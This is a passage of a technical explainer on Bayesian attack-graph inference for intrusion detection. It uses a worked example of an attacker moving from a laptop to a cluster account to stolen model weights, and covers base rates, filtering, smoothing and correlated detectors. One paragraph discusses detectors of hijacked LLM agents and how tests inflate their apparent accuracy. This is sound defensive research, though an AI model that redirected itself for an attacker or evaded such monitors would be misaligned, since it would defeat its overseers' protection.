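The storage detector monitors W itself, so the ceiling does not apply to its evidence. After the two upstream alerts, the odds of W are 0.341 / 0.659 = 0.516. Silence from the storage detector multiplies these odds by 0.4 / 0.99, which gives odds of 0.209, or a probability of 17.3%. An alert instead multiplies them by 60, which gives odds of 31.0, or a probability of 96.9%. The alert also raises the probability of C from 85.1% to 99.3%, because the attacker in this graph cannot reach the weights without the cluster account.

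A storage alert without any upstream evidence would raise W to only 31.4%. The likelihood ratio is 60 in both cases, but the upstream alerts raise the prior odds from 0.0076 to 0.516. Upstream alerts therefore largely determine how seriously to take a storage alert, even though they can't establish that an attacker has reached the weights.

In *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016) show a similar limit in an example of a small corporate network. An alert, which they treat as perfectly reliable, establishes that an attacker controls the mail server, but this raises the probability that the database server behind it is compromised only from 79.9% to 84.8%. The starting figure is high because their model assumes an active attacker, and the final one stays well below 100% because the attacker still has to exploit a flaw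 in the database server.

If an administrator then fixes the flaw that leads from the mail server to the database, the figure drops to 24.2%. That is a sensible estimate of the future risk to a database that the attacker has not yet reached, but it would be wrong as an estimate of what has already happened, since a patch does not undo an earlier break-in. Likewise, in the example network, closing the route from the cluster to the weights after an alert would protect the weights for the rest of the month but would not change the 16.1% probability that the attacker has already used that route.

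### A month without alerts

If none of the three detectors alerts all month, each silence lowers the probability of compromise a little. Silence from the laptop detector reduces L to 1.1%, and therefore C from 1.89% to 0.73%. Silence from the cluster detector multiplies the odds of C by 0.3 / 0.98, which reduces its probability to 0.22%.

The effect of the storage detector's silence on C takes one more step. If C is true, the storage detector stays silent with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.754, which allows for both possible states of W. If C is false, the figure is 0.99. The odds of C are therefore multiplied by 0.754 / 0.99, leaving 0.17%. Given C and the storage detector's silence, W has a probability of 0.16 / 0.754 = 21.2%, so

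P(W given three silences) = 0.1706% × 0.212 = 0.036%

That is about one month in 2,760, compared with one in 132 before anyone checked the detectors. All three are silent in 88% of months.

Before the month's evidence, the laptop was more likely to be compromised than the server. After the three silences, the server is twice as likely to be compromised as the laptop, at 1.7% against 0.85%, because no detector could have raised an alert about the server directly. The lack of alerts further along the route lowers the server's probability only slightly, from 2%.

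On average, the small decreases in probability after silence must balance the large increases after alerts. The cluster detector alerts in 3.3% of months, and an alert raises C to 40.3%. In the other 96.7% of months, silence lowers C to 0.59%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 1.89%, which equals the prior. An analyst who raises estimates after alerts but never lowers them after silence will therefore overestimate the risk on average.

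### What message passing computes

The general method is to add up the probabilities of all combinations of event states that match the evidence. An event's posterior probability is the share of that total in which the event is true. Four events have only 16 combinations, but listing every combination is impractical for a large network.

Message passing gives the same kind of answer without the full list. A message is a small table of numbers that summarizes what is known on one side of a connection in the graph. The odds of C after all three alerts are the product of three numbers. The laptop alert and the priors give odds of 0.164. The cluster detector contributes a ratio of 35. The storage alert, after allowing for the uncertain step from C to W, contributes (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.01) / 0.01 = 24.6. The product is odds of 141, or a probability of 99.3%.

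In their earlier work on exact inference, Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the program can store these messages and reuse them to find the probability of every node, without a separate calculation for each. When a new alert arrives, the program recalculates only the parts that depend on it.

### Why a good detector's alerts can be mostly false

The example's detectors become more discriminating towards the weight store, yet a lone alert becomes less credible.

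| Detector | Prior odds of its event | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Probability after a lone alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1 to 19 | 16 | 45.7% |
| Cluster | 1 to 52 | 35 | 40.3% |
| Storage | 1 to 131 | 60 | 31.4% |

More than two thirds of the storage detector's alerts are false, even though it has the lowest false-alarm rate of the three. Compromise becomes rarer with each step along the route, and the better detectors do not fully offset this. This is the base-rate problem. People who judge an alert only by the quality of the detector tend to ignore the base rate, which is the prior probability of compromise.

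*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduced the problem to intrusion detection with a medical example. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few dozen computers and users. Each day it produces a million log records and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. The chance that a given record belongs to an intrusion is therefore 20 in a million, or 0.00002. The table shows the share of alarms that are genuine for different error rates.

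| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 93% |

Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% adds only nine percentage points, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value adds 35. This is why Axelsson calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. The argument depends on intrusions being very rare compared with the records the detector examines, but not on the exact figures, which are assumptions about an imaginary site.

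The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), adds evidence from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. If security staff react the same way, they will start to ignore genuine alarms too, and the detection rate of the whole system, including the staff, will fall.

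Although the rarity of intrusions makes alarms less reliable, it makes silence more reliable. At Axelsson's site, a record that triggers no alarm has at least a 99.998% probability of being harmless. Even a detector that never raised an alarm would reach that figure, because 99.998% of all records are harmless. A vendor's claim that silence is almost always right is therefore little evidence that the detector works. The relevant measure is how far silence lowers the probability of an intrusion, which depends on the miss rate.

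*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) sets out the same arithmetic for systems that flag suspects in a population. When targets are much rarer than false positives, most of the people flagged are innocent, however high the likelihood ratio. Because the detection rate cannot exceed 100%, most alerts will be false whenever the false-alarm rate is higher than the prior odds, even if the detector misses nothing. The cluster detector's false-alarm rate of 2% is just above the prior odds of 1.93%, so perfect detection would raise the genuine share of its alerts only from 40.3% to 49.1%.

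### Base rates in tests and in practice

Evaluations can hide the problem by including a far higher proportion of attacks than a defender would meet. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that examine the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has redirected it. In the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples.

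One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested had a 0.879 probability of giving a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alerts were genuine.

Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4. In a test set where half the sessions were attacks, the same ratio would make 80% of alerts genuine. The ranking score would be 0.879 in either case because it does not depend on how common attacks are. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that closely resembled attacks also moved the genuine share of alerts between 3.9% and 11.7%.

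Real alert queues look even worse. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that the security team of an American supercomputing centre received over about four years, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Of these alerts, 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation.

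In the example network, failed attacks and benign triggers would both count as false alarms, because the attacker does not control the machine. A rule can work as its author intended and still have a high false-alarm rate for the event in the graph. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how teams suppress unwanted alerts, describes the base-rate problem as structural partly for this reason. Teams often respond by adding exclusions that stop a rule from alerting on known harmless activity. An exclusion lowers the false-alarm rate, but it may also hide an attacker whose activity looks the same, so the detection rate may need revising too.

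However, the 0.01% is not the probability that any given alert indicates a successful attack, because alerts differ in kind and one attack can produce many of them. In a 2021 incident that Yang and colleagues reconstruct, a single compromised server set off more than a thousand alerts. An absence of alerts doesn't rule out an attack either, since network alerts could not have revealed four of the eleven successful attacks in the period.

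The attack graph helps with the base-rate problem by using one alert to change the prior for the next. In 10,000 months of the example, the cluster detector alerts in about 329, of which 133 are genuine. The laptop and cluster detectors both alert in about 101, of which 86 are genuine. But an attacker controls the cluster account in 189 months, so a team that acted only when both detectors alerted would miss more than half of the compromises. With a probability for each case, the team can respond to every cluster alert (40.3%) and do more when the laptop detector has also alerted (85.1%).

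### A 2026 calculation for a ransomware attack

The prior is easy to get wrong, and *From Reconnaissance to Response* shows how much can depend on it. The paper models a company like MGM Resorts, which suffered a ransomware attack in 2023. It starts from a 2% probability of an active breach on any given day, as in the example of silence in the previous section. It puts the detection rate at 0.9 and the false-alarm rate at 0.03, within a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.05. After an alert,

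P(breach) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) = 38%

The paper recommends isolating parts of the network once the probability of compromise reaches 21.9%, which is the $15 million cost of isolation divided by the $68.4 million expected loss from an unchecked breach. One alert is therefore enough to justify isolation. This holds at both ends of the range of false-alarm rates, since the probability after one alert is 65% at a rate of 0.01 and 27% at a rate of 0.05.

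The 2% prior is hard to reconcile with the paper's estimate of 0.84 successful attacks a year, which works out to a probability of about 0.23% a day. Using 0.23% as the prior gives very different results.

| False-alarm rate | Breach after an alert, prior 2% | Breach after an alert, prior 0.23% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65% | 17% |
| 0.03 | 38% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 4.0% |

With the lower prior of 0.23%, a single alert never raises the probability of compromise to the threshold. The two priors would agree if each breach stayed active for about nine days, since 2% is the chance that a breach is under way on a given day and 0.23% is the chance that one begins that day, but the paper does not make that argument. Even if the 2% is right, a false-alarm rate of 0.03 means false alarms on about eleven days a year, and isolating the network on each of those days would cost about $160 million.

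### Checking alerts against other evidence

A defender who cannot lower the false-alarm rate can look for a different kind of evidence. *Reasoning about Complementary Intrusion Evidence* (Zhai, Ning and colleagues, 2004) combines alerts with checks on the computer's state, such as vulnerability scans, antivirus logs and reports of altered files. These checks can show whether the attack was possible and whether it had its expected effect.

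Their program builds a Bayesian network in which each alert links the conditions the attack needs to the changes it would cause. For example, an alert for an attack on a remote-login program has a 0.6 probability of representing a successful attack if the login program is running and vulnerable, and 0 otherwise. The probability rises if a later check finds that the login program has stopped, as the attack would cause it to.

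The 0.6 is based on how often such alerts were genuine in the past, so it already includes the base rate. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it varies with the frequency of attacks. A team that used the same value on a network with fewer attacks would overestimate the threat.

The method was tested on three computers: an attacker, a victim and a machine running Snort. In the most fully described scenario, the attacker broke into a file-transfer server and tried to install a remote-control program called BackOrifice, which the antivirus software quarantined. The attacker then shut down the antivirus software, installed BackOrifice and used it to change a web page. Snort raised two genuine alerts, as well as 325 false ones set off by recorded background traffic.

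| Alert | Probability before checks | Probability after checks |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at the file-transfer server | 0.3 | 1 |
| Use of BackOrifice | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 169 false alerts of various kinds | 0.25 | 0 |
| 156 false alerts about a network-management protocol | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The checks separated most of the false alerts from the genuine ones. The probabilities of the 156 network-management alerts did not change because no check was relevant to them. The BackOrifice alert stopped at 0.6 because the attacker could also have altered the web page through an ordinary command shell, which is another case of explaining away. The program gave the command shell a higher probability, although the attacker had used BackOrifice.

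The method can also suggest attacks that the detector missed. If a check finds a change that no alert accounts for, such as antivirus software that has stopped running, the program adds a possible attack that would explain it. Across five scenarios, it proposed ten such attacks, and six of them were successful attacks that Snort had missed.

The probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 are too extreme for ordinary use because they follow from the assumptions that checks never make mistakes and that only a known attack could cause the change. In practice, an administrator might stop a program for maintenance, and an intruder with full control of a machine might tamper with the scanner.

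An imperfect check can be added to the example network as another sensor node. Suppose a scan of the cluster finds signs of an intruder in 90% of the months when C is true and 1% of the months when it is false. After a cluster alert, the probability of C is 40.3%. A positive scan would raise it to 98.4% and put the probability of W at 39.4%. A clean scan would lower the probability of C to 6.4% and put that of W at 2.6%.

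Zhai and colleagues also note that their method lowers the probability of alerts for failed attacks, because it considers only whether an attack succeeded. This works for deciding whether the attacker controls the machine. But a failed attempt still shows that somebody is trying to get in, and a defender who discards the alert loses that warning. Keeping the warning requires a separate node for the attempt, as in the design by Xie and colleagues.

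## How the estimate changes over time

The calculations so far cover one month and treat its evidence as a single batch. In practice, alerts arrive day by day, and the attacker may advance between them. Filtering handles both by updating the probability of the network's current state in two steps whenever new evidence arrives.

### Predict, then correct

The prediction step allows for what the attacker may have done since the last update. The correction step applies Bayes' rule to the latest alerts and silences. If x is a complete list of which nodes the attacker holds, the two steps are

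predicted P(x today) = sum over every x′ of P(x today given x′ yesterday) × P(x′ yesterday)

corrected P(x today) = P(today's alerts and silences given x) × predicted P(x today) / total

where the total is the sum of the numerator over every x. The corrected probabilities become the starting point for tomorrow.

This is a hidden Markov model. The state is hidden because the defender sees only the detectors' reports, and the model is Markov because tomorrow's state depends on the past only through today's state. Yesterday's probabilities therefore summarise all the earlier evidence, so the defender doesn't need to go back to old alerts.

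On an attack graph, the arrows determine how the state can change. If the attacker does not yet hold a node, the chance of losing it in the next period is

1 − (1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂)…

with one factor for each parent that the attacker already holds. Each ρ is the chance that the attacker crosses that link in one period, so this is the noisy-OR applied once per period. A node that the attacker holds stays compromised unless the defender cleans it, and cleaning fails with some probability α. For the correction step, the sensor nodes supply the probability of the day's alerts and silences, exactly as before.

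An attacker in this model can cross at most one link per period, because each node depends on its parents' state in the previous period. With daily periods, an attacker who takes the laptop on Monday cannot read the weights before Wednesday. If real attackers move faster, the model needs shorter periods, with rates converted to match. A daily detection rate of 0.3 corresponds to about 1.5% an hour. Cerotti, Codetta Raiteri and colleagues (2024), who describe *SecuriDN*, a tool for modelling attacks on energy networks, note that shorter periods follow continuous time more closely but require more computation.

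### The weight store, day by day

The simplest case covers only the weight store and has one hidden event, which is that an attacker has reached the weights. Suppose this has a 0.1% chance of happening each day until it happens, and stays true from then on. A detector has a daily detection rate of 0.3 and a daily false-alarm rate of 0.01.

These invented daily figures are separate from the monthly ones. A 0.1% daily chance of compromise adds up to 3.0% over 30 days, about four times the monthly prior of 0.76%. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 a day raises three or four false alarms a year.

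If p is yesterday's probability of compromise, today's prediction is p + 0.001 × (1 − p). An alert then multiplies the odds by 0.3 / 0.01 = 30, and the absence of an alert multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.99 ≈ 0.71. If the store is certainly uncompromised at the start, a run of days without alerts gives the following estimates.

| Days elapsed | Detector silent throughout | No detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.10% |
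| 5 | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 0.24% | 3.0% |

With the detector, the probability levels off at 0.24%. Each day the prediction step raises it to 0.34%, and the absence of an alert lowers it back to 0.24%. It never reaches zero because an attacker who got in over the last few days could easily have gone unnoticed. An attacker who got in three weeks ago is less likely to have remained undetected, because they would have had to escape detection every day since.

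An alert after a long silence raises the predicted probability of compromise from 0.34% to 9.3%. The 0.34% corresponds to odds of 0.0034, and multiplying by the alert's likelihood ratio of 30 gives odds of 0.103. The estimate then depends heavily on whether the detector alerts again the next day.

| Next day | Probability that an attacker has reached the weights |
|---|---|
| Second alert | 75.7% |
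| Silence | 6.8% |

After a single alert, the probability takes eight days without another alert to fall below 1%. The 75.7% estimate assumes that a false alarm is no more likely the day after another false alarm. If a new backup job set off the first alert and is still running, the second alert adds very little evidence of a compromise.

The plateau at 0.24% rests on a stronger assumption: an attacker who has reached the weights has an independent 30% chance of setting off the detector each day. That assumption suits a detector that responds to continued access. If the detector responds only to the break-in itself, an attacker who gets past it on the first day causes no genuine alerts afterwards. The probability after 30 days without an alert is then 2.1%, which is nearly nine times as high and not far below the 3.0% for having no detector. Neither kind of detector helps against an attacker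 who can evade it altogether. A defender who wants to rely on a long period without alerts has to know whether the detector responds to continued access or only to the break-in.

### Filtering on attack graphs

*Optimal Defense Policies for Partially Observable Spreading Processes on Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2015) models an attack that spreads through the graph step by step while the defender keeps a probability for each possible state. The defender uses these probabilities to decide which network services to switch off, weighing the security gained against the disruption. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which someone must act repeatedly without knowing the true state.

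In the 2015 model, detectors can miss attacks but never raise false alarms. The model also reduces computation by allowing only states in which the attacker holds everything needed for the steps already taken. On the route from laptop to cluster to weights, that leaves four states instead of eight. This reduction would disappear if the defender could clean the laptop while the attacker kept the cluster account.

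A second paper, *A POMDP Approach to the Dynamic Defense of Large-Scale Cyber Networks* (2018), applied the method to larger graphs. Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis (2019) describe this work in *Control-Theoretic Approaches to Cyber-Security*. They explain that the defender draws possible states at random from the current probabilities and simulates what the attacker might do next under different defences, which avoids working out a response to every situation in advance. They acknowledge that the filter relies on the attacker's habits staying the same over time, which they find hard to justify in practice.

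One response is to learn the probabilities during the attack. In *Adaptive Cyber Defense Against Multi-Stage Attacks Using Learning-Based POMDP*, Hu, Zhu and Liu (2020) start with arbitrary estimates of how likely the network is to move from one state to another. The true moves are hidden, so they revise these estimates by counting moves between the states that looked most likely at the time. A wrong guess about the state therefore also distorts the estimated probabilities.

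The same calculation was also applied to attack graphs in a separate line of work, as the Boolean Kalman filter. This filter adapts the ordinary Kalman filter, which tracks continuous quantities such as an aircraft's position, to variables that are either true or false. *Particle Filters for Partially-Observed Boolean Dynamical Systems* (2017) gives gene activity as an example of such a variable. The filter performs the two steps above and then classifies each variable as true if its probability exceeds 50%, which minimises the expected number of misclassified variables.

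Judging each variable separately can give a different answer from picking the most likely overall state. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the attacker holds nothing, a 30% chance that they hold the laptop and the cluster account, and a 30% chance that they hold the laptop and the inference server. The most likely single state is a clean network, but the laptop is 60% likely to be compromised, and a defender needs that second probability to decide whether to investigate the laptop.

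For the weight store, even the 50% rule is too crude, because it labels compromise probabilities of 0.24% and 9.3% both as "clean". The defender should keep using the probabilities themselves.

*Optimal Detection for Bayesian Attack Graphs under Uncertainty in Monitoring and Reimaging* (Kazeminajafabadi, Ghoreishi and Imani, 2024) applies the filter to a simulated network of ten nodes. The detectors miss 20% of compromises and, as in the 2015 model, never raise false alarms. Only some nodes are monitored in each period, and reimaging a machine (reinstalling its software) fails 20% of the time.

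The estimates were more accurate when the defender didn't reimage any machines. Compromised machines then stay compromised, so the defender has fewer changes to track, although the attacker ends up with most of the network. Detection error was highest when reimaging failed about half the time, because the defender was then least sure whether it had worked. Reimaging a machine is still usually worthwhile, but the defender can expect to be less sure of the network's state afterwards.

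### Why the exact filter does not scale

The exact filter needs a probability for every combination of node states. A network of n nodes has 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 nodes. The prediction step needs an even larger table, with 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ entries, because it links every combination to every other. For 14 nodes, that is already about 268 million entries.

Keeping a separate probability for each node would take far less computation, but it would leave out how the nodes' states are related. For example, if the cluster account is 40% likely to be compromised and the weight store 16%, we still can't tell whether the attacker can hold the store without the account.

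Collins, Gherna and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient State Estimation of a Networked FlipIt Model*, accept that loss. Their mean-field estimator, named after a technique from the study of epidemics, stores one probability per machine and treats the machines as independent. For a machine with probability p, whose parents have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the prediction is

p + (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − ρ₁p₁)(1 − ρ₂p₂)…]

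multiplied by α if the defender has just cleaned the machine. The correction step is then ordinary Bayes' rule, applied to each machine using only that machine's own detector.

Collins and colleagues prove that each step is exact if the machines are independent before it. They justify assuming independence by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that adds the least information beyond what is known. But the machines are usually no longer independent after prediction, because an attacker on one machine makes its neighbours more likely to be compromised. The correction that follows is therefore usually only approximate, even if the machines were independent at the start of the day.

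The example network shows how much this can matter. Take the 40.3% probability of C after a cluster alert, and suppose that the attacker has not yet reached the weights, that no further evidence arrives, and that an attacker with the cluster account has a 10% chance a day of reaching them. If C stays at 40.3%, the probability of W after 30 days is

exact: 0.403 × (1 − 0.9³⁰) = 38.6%

mean-field: 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.403)³⁰ = 70.9%

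The exact probability of W cannot exceed 40.3%, because there is no attacker on the cluster in the other 59.7% of cases. The mean-field calculation effectively redraws each day whether the attacker holds the cluster account, so the risk keeps accumulating and the estimated probability of W eventually exceeds 40.3%, even though only an attacker on the cluster can cause W.

The approximation also prevents an alert at one node from changing the probabilities of nodes upstream. In the monthly example, a storage alert alone raised the probability of C from 1.9% to 32.2%. A mean-field correction would change the probability of W but not of C, because C has its own detector and no arrow runs from W to C. The approximation loses explaining away for the same reason.

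Collins and colleagues nevertheless found that, in simulations of networks of five to ten machines, the two methods correctly identified the state of nearly the same share of machines. The exact filter took hours at 14 machines, the largest size they tried, and they expect it to be impractical at 30. They ran the mean-field estimator on up to 300 machines, and on large ring-shaped networks it was right about roughly 93% of machines.

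Those tests favored the approximation. An outside attacker was certainly present and every machine had its own detector, so a wrong prediction rarely lasted long. The score also counts only rounded verdicts of "compromised" or "clean", so probabilities of 0.24% and 9.3% score the same. One test was meant to match the conditions used by Kazeminajafabadi and colleagues, but it sets the detection rate at 0.2, which is the miss rate in their paper.

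A follow-up paper, *Tractable Defense Against Advanced Persistent Threats in Networks* (Collins, Paarporn and colleagues, 2026), used both methods to predict the total cost of 1,000 randomly chosen cleaning plans on a network of eight machines. The cost rises with the number of compromised machines and the number of cleanings. When the machines started out independent, the mean-field method slightly overestimated the cost of every plan. This is the same kind of error as the 70.9% above.

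They then started with either all the odd-numbered machines or all the even-numbered ones compromised, with equal probability. The errors became much larger, and the approximation now nearly always underestimated the spread. Seven of the network's eight links join an odd-numbered machine to an even-numbered one, so almost every link connected a compromised machine to a clean one, and the attack could spread faster than the approximation allowed. Real intrusions are more likely to resemble the cluster and the weight store, where one compromise depends on another and the approximation tends to overestimate the spread.

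Collins and colleagues expect the approximation to be most accurate on large, densely connected, symmetrical networks and less accurate on sparse, irregular ones. It will therefore probably be less accurate on attack graphs, which often consist of a few narrow routes to a valuable target.

Cerotti and colleagues describe a method between these two, the Boyen–Koller algorithm, which keeps joint probabilities within groups of nodes and treats the groups as independent. The result is exact if all the nodes are in one group and crudest if each node has its own. A large company could sensibly group together the laptops, servers and accounts on the routes to the weights, and approximate the rest.

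### Controlled now, ever reached, copied

Once a defender can clean machines, "compromised" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. The attacker may control access to the weight store now, may have reached it at some time, or may have copied the weights. Cleaning can end the attacker's control, but it can't undo earlier access or recover a stolen copy.

Suppose that after the second alert, with the probability of compromise at 75.7%, the team rebuilds the store's servers and replaces every credential. Assume that this fails to remove an attacker 20% of the time, and that there is a 50% chance that an attacker who has reached the weights has had time to copy them. If no new break-ins occur and the detector then stays silent for ten days, the probabilities are as follows.

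| | After the second alert | Just after cleaning | After ten silent days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled now | 75.7% | 15.1% | 0.55% |
| Ever reached | 75.7% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Weights copied | 37.9% | 37.9% | 36% |

For model weights, the bottom row matters most, and it has hardly changed after ten quiet days. A dashboard that showed only the top row would make the incident look over, which might be close to the truth for a web server.

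Without the cleaning, the same ten silent days would have reduced the probability of "ever reached" to about 9%, because an attacker who was still there would probably have set off the detector. After the cleaning, the detector stays silent whether the attacker was removed or never existed, so its silence can't show whether the store was reached earlier. The team should still clean the store to protect it, but should save logs and disk images first.

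The filters of Kazeminajafabadi and colleagues and of Collins and colleagues estimate only current control. To track the other two meanings, the model needs a separate node for each, which can become true but never returns to false. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* uses a version of the filter in which a compromised agent stays compromised for the rest of the mission, so the first two meanings coincide. The same is true of the daily model of the weight store until somebody cleans the store.

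### Revising last week's estimate

Filtering estimates today's state from the evidence up to today. Smoothing uses the same evidence to estimate an earlier state:

smoothed P(x on day t) = filtered P(x on day t) × P(later evidence given x on day t) / total

The total again makes the probabilities add up to 1. A program gets the middle term by working backwards from the latest day.

This example uses the daily model before any cleaning, with the first alert coming today after a long silence. A week ago, the filter gave a 0.24% probability that an attacker had reached the weights. Six days without an alert followed, then today's alert. The probability of that sequence is 3.5% if the attacker had already reached the weights a week ago and 1.0% if not, which raises the estimate for a week ago to 0.83%.

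| Day | Estimate made on that day | Revised after today's alert | Revised after a second alert tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week ago | 0.24% | 0.83% | 6.7% |
| Yesterday | 0.24% | 6.6% | 53.1% |
| Today | 9.3% | 9.3% | 75.0% |

A period without alerts also changes the estimated probability that the network was compromised at an earlier date. By yesterday evening, six days without an alert had reduced the estimate for last week from 0.24% to 0.03%, and today's alert then raised it to 0.83%.

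Smoothing leaves the current estimate unchanged, because the filtered estimate already includes all the evidence. Its use is in estimating how long an attacker may have had access, and so how much they could have copied. After two alerts, there is a 75.7% chance that an attacker has reached the weights, but only a 6.7% chance that this happened at least a week ago. The lower figure is some reassurance if copying the weights unnoticed would take a week, but very little if it would take an hour.

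*Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking* uses a simpler method than smoothing to estimate when an agent was compromised. When the filter finds that an agent is compromised, the program searches that agent's stored measurements for the last one that was close enough to the expected value, and treats that moment as the last trustworthy one. Unlike smoothing, which would give a probability for each day, this method gives a single date and can't show how uncertain that date is.

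### Alerts that arrive late

An alert may reach the defender days after the activity that caused it, perhaps because a laptop was offline or a log server had a backlog. An analyst's verdict on an old alert also arrives late. The filter should apply such evidence to the day it concerns, then recalculate the estimate for each day since.

Suppose the storage detector alerts on Monday after a long silence and stays silent from Tuesday to Thursday, but Monday's alert doesn't arrive until Thursday. Until then, the defender has Monday recorded as silent and estimates the probability of compromise at 0.24%.

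| How the defender enters the alert on Thursday | Thursday's probability |
|---|---|
| As Monday's alert, followed by three silent days | 3.7% |
| As Thursday's alert | 9.3% |

The second method ignores the evidence from the three days without alerts. This error is more serious if the team cleaned the store on Monday night, because a Monday alert then points to an intruder who has probably gone, while a Thursday alert would suggest that the cleaning failed.

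Recalculating is easy if the defender has saved each day's probabilities and observations for at least as long as an alert can be delayed. Smoothing also uses these records, so the defender should keep them after filtering.

Known delays should affect the estimate even before a late alert arrives, because alerts from recent days may still be on their way. If every report takes a day to arrive, the defender can use evidence only up to yesterday and has to predict today's probability from it. After a long run without alerts, the probability then stays at 0.34%, compared with 0.24% without the delay. If reports take a week, it stays at 0.94%.

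Delays in sharing information between teams can also distort the estimate. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) considers several defenders of one network who cannot share alerts and actions immediately. Each acts on the shared history and on recent local observations that the others don't have yet. The method therefore keeps probabilities for what each defender may privately know as well as for the state of the network. In the example network, a storage team that has not yet heard about a laptop alert would underestimate the risk to the weights, even if its own calculations were perfect.

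## When detectors fail together

The earlier sections combined detectors by multiplying their likelihood ratios. That is correct only if the detectors err independently once the true state of the network is fixed. For two detectors on the cluster account, the condition is

P(both alert given C) = P(first alerts given C) × P(second alerts given C)

with a matching equation for months when C is false. Kim and Dán build the same assumption into their filter, where each alert is independent of the others given the attacker's exploits and type.

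Alerts can be closely related without breaking this condition. The cluster detector alerts in 3.3% of all months. A second detector with the same rates and independent errors would alert in 29.4% of the months when the first one does, because the first alert makes a real intruder more likely. To find out whether two detectors share errors, a team therefore has to compare them over periods when it knows whether an intruder was present, such as months later confirmed clean.

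Detectors make the same errors for several reasons. Two products may read the same log or apply the same published rule, so one misleading entry causes an error in both. A harmless event, such as an administrator's scan of the network, can trigger false alerts in detectors that share no code or data. And an attacker skilled enough to evade one detector can probably evade others.

Correlation among antivirus products is well documented because researchers can run dozens of them on the same file. *MalDICT* (2023), a paper on a malware dataset, lists eleven products that use the BitDefender engine to varying degrees. Other products have a common owner or copy their competitors' results. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reviews one study of 734,000 programs and about 80 engines, which found groups of highly correlated engines,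 and another study that found widespread copying. *MalDICT* adds that the causes of some of the correlation are poorly understood, so a list of owners and licences will not identify every related pair.

### Two alerts from one false alarm

Suppose the example network has two cluster detectors, each with the usual detection rate of 0.7 and false-alarm rate of 0.02, and both alert. If they err independently, the odds of C are 0.0193 × 35 × 35 = 23.6. The probability of C is then 95.9%, and the probability of W is 38.4%, close to its ceiling of 40%.

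Suppose the second detector repeats 80% of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its true alarms. Once the first has alerted, the second alert has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. It raises the odds of C from 0.676 to 0.760, so the probability of C is 43.2%. The probability of W rises from 16.1% after one alert to 17.3% after both.

Each detector still has a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, so their individual records would not reveal that they tend to err in the same months. Both raise a false alarm in 1.6% of the months without an intruder on the cluster, forty times as often as independent detectors would.

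| Reports | Chance if C is true | Chance if C is false | W | W if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alert | 0.63 | 0.016 | 17.3% | 38.4% |
| Exactly one alerts | 0.14 | 0.008 | 10.1% | 6.9% |
| Neither alerts | 0.23 | 0.976 | 0.18% | 0.07% |

In the other two rows, the independent calculation underestimates the probability of compromise. When neither detector alerts, it is too low because the detectors tend to miss the same intrusions. When only one alerts, it is too low because most false alarms now come in pairs, so a lone alert is less likely to be false.

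How much the second alert adds depends mainly on the share of false alarms the detectors have in common. The next table varies that share and keeps the 90% figure for true alerts.

| Share of false alarms repeated | W after both alert |
|---|---|
| 2% | 38.7% |
| 10% | 34.4% |
| 20% | 30.1% |
| 50% | 21.9% |
| 80% | 17.3% |
| 100% | 15.1% |

The first row shows that repeating true alerts does no harm by itself. In the last row, the second alert slightly lowers W because a second alert always accompanies a false alarm but only usually accompanies a true one.

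Detectors on different machines can share errors too. In the example network, alerts from the laptop and cluster detectors together put W at 34.1%. Suppose a company-wide software update sometimes sets off both, so that when neither machine has an intruder and the cluster detector raises a false alarm, the laptop detector also alerts 50% of the time instead of 5%. The two alerts then put W at 18.5%. Shared errors therefore weaken one of the main attractions of an attack graph, which is that alerts along a route corroborate each other.

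The general solution is to use the probability of the whole pattern of reports. Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008), in *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, rank alerts by the ratio

P(all the reports given an intrusion) / P(all the reports given no intrusion)

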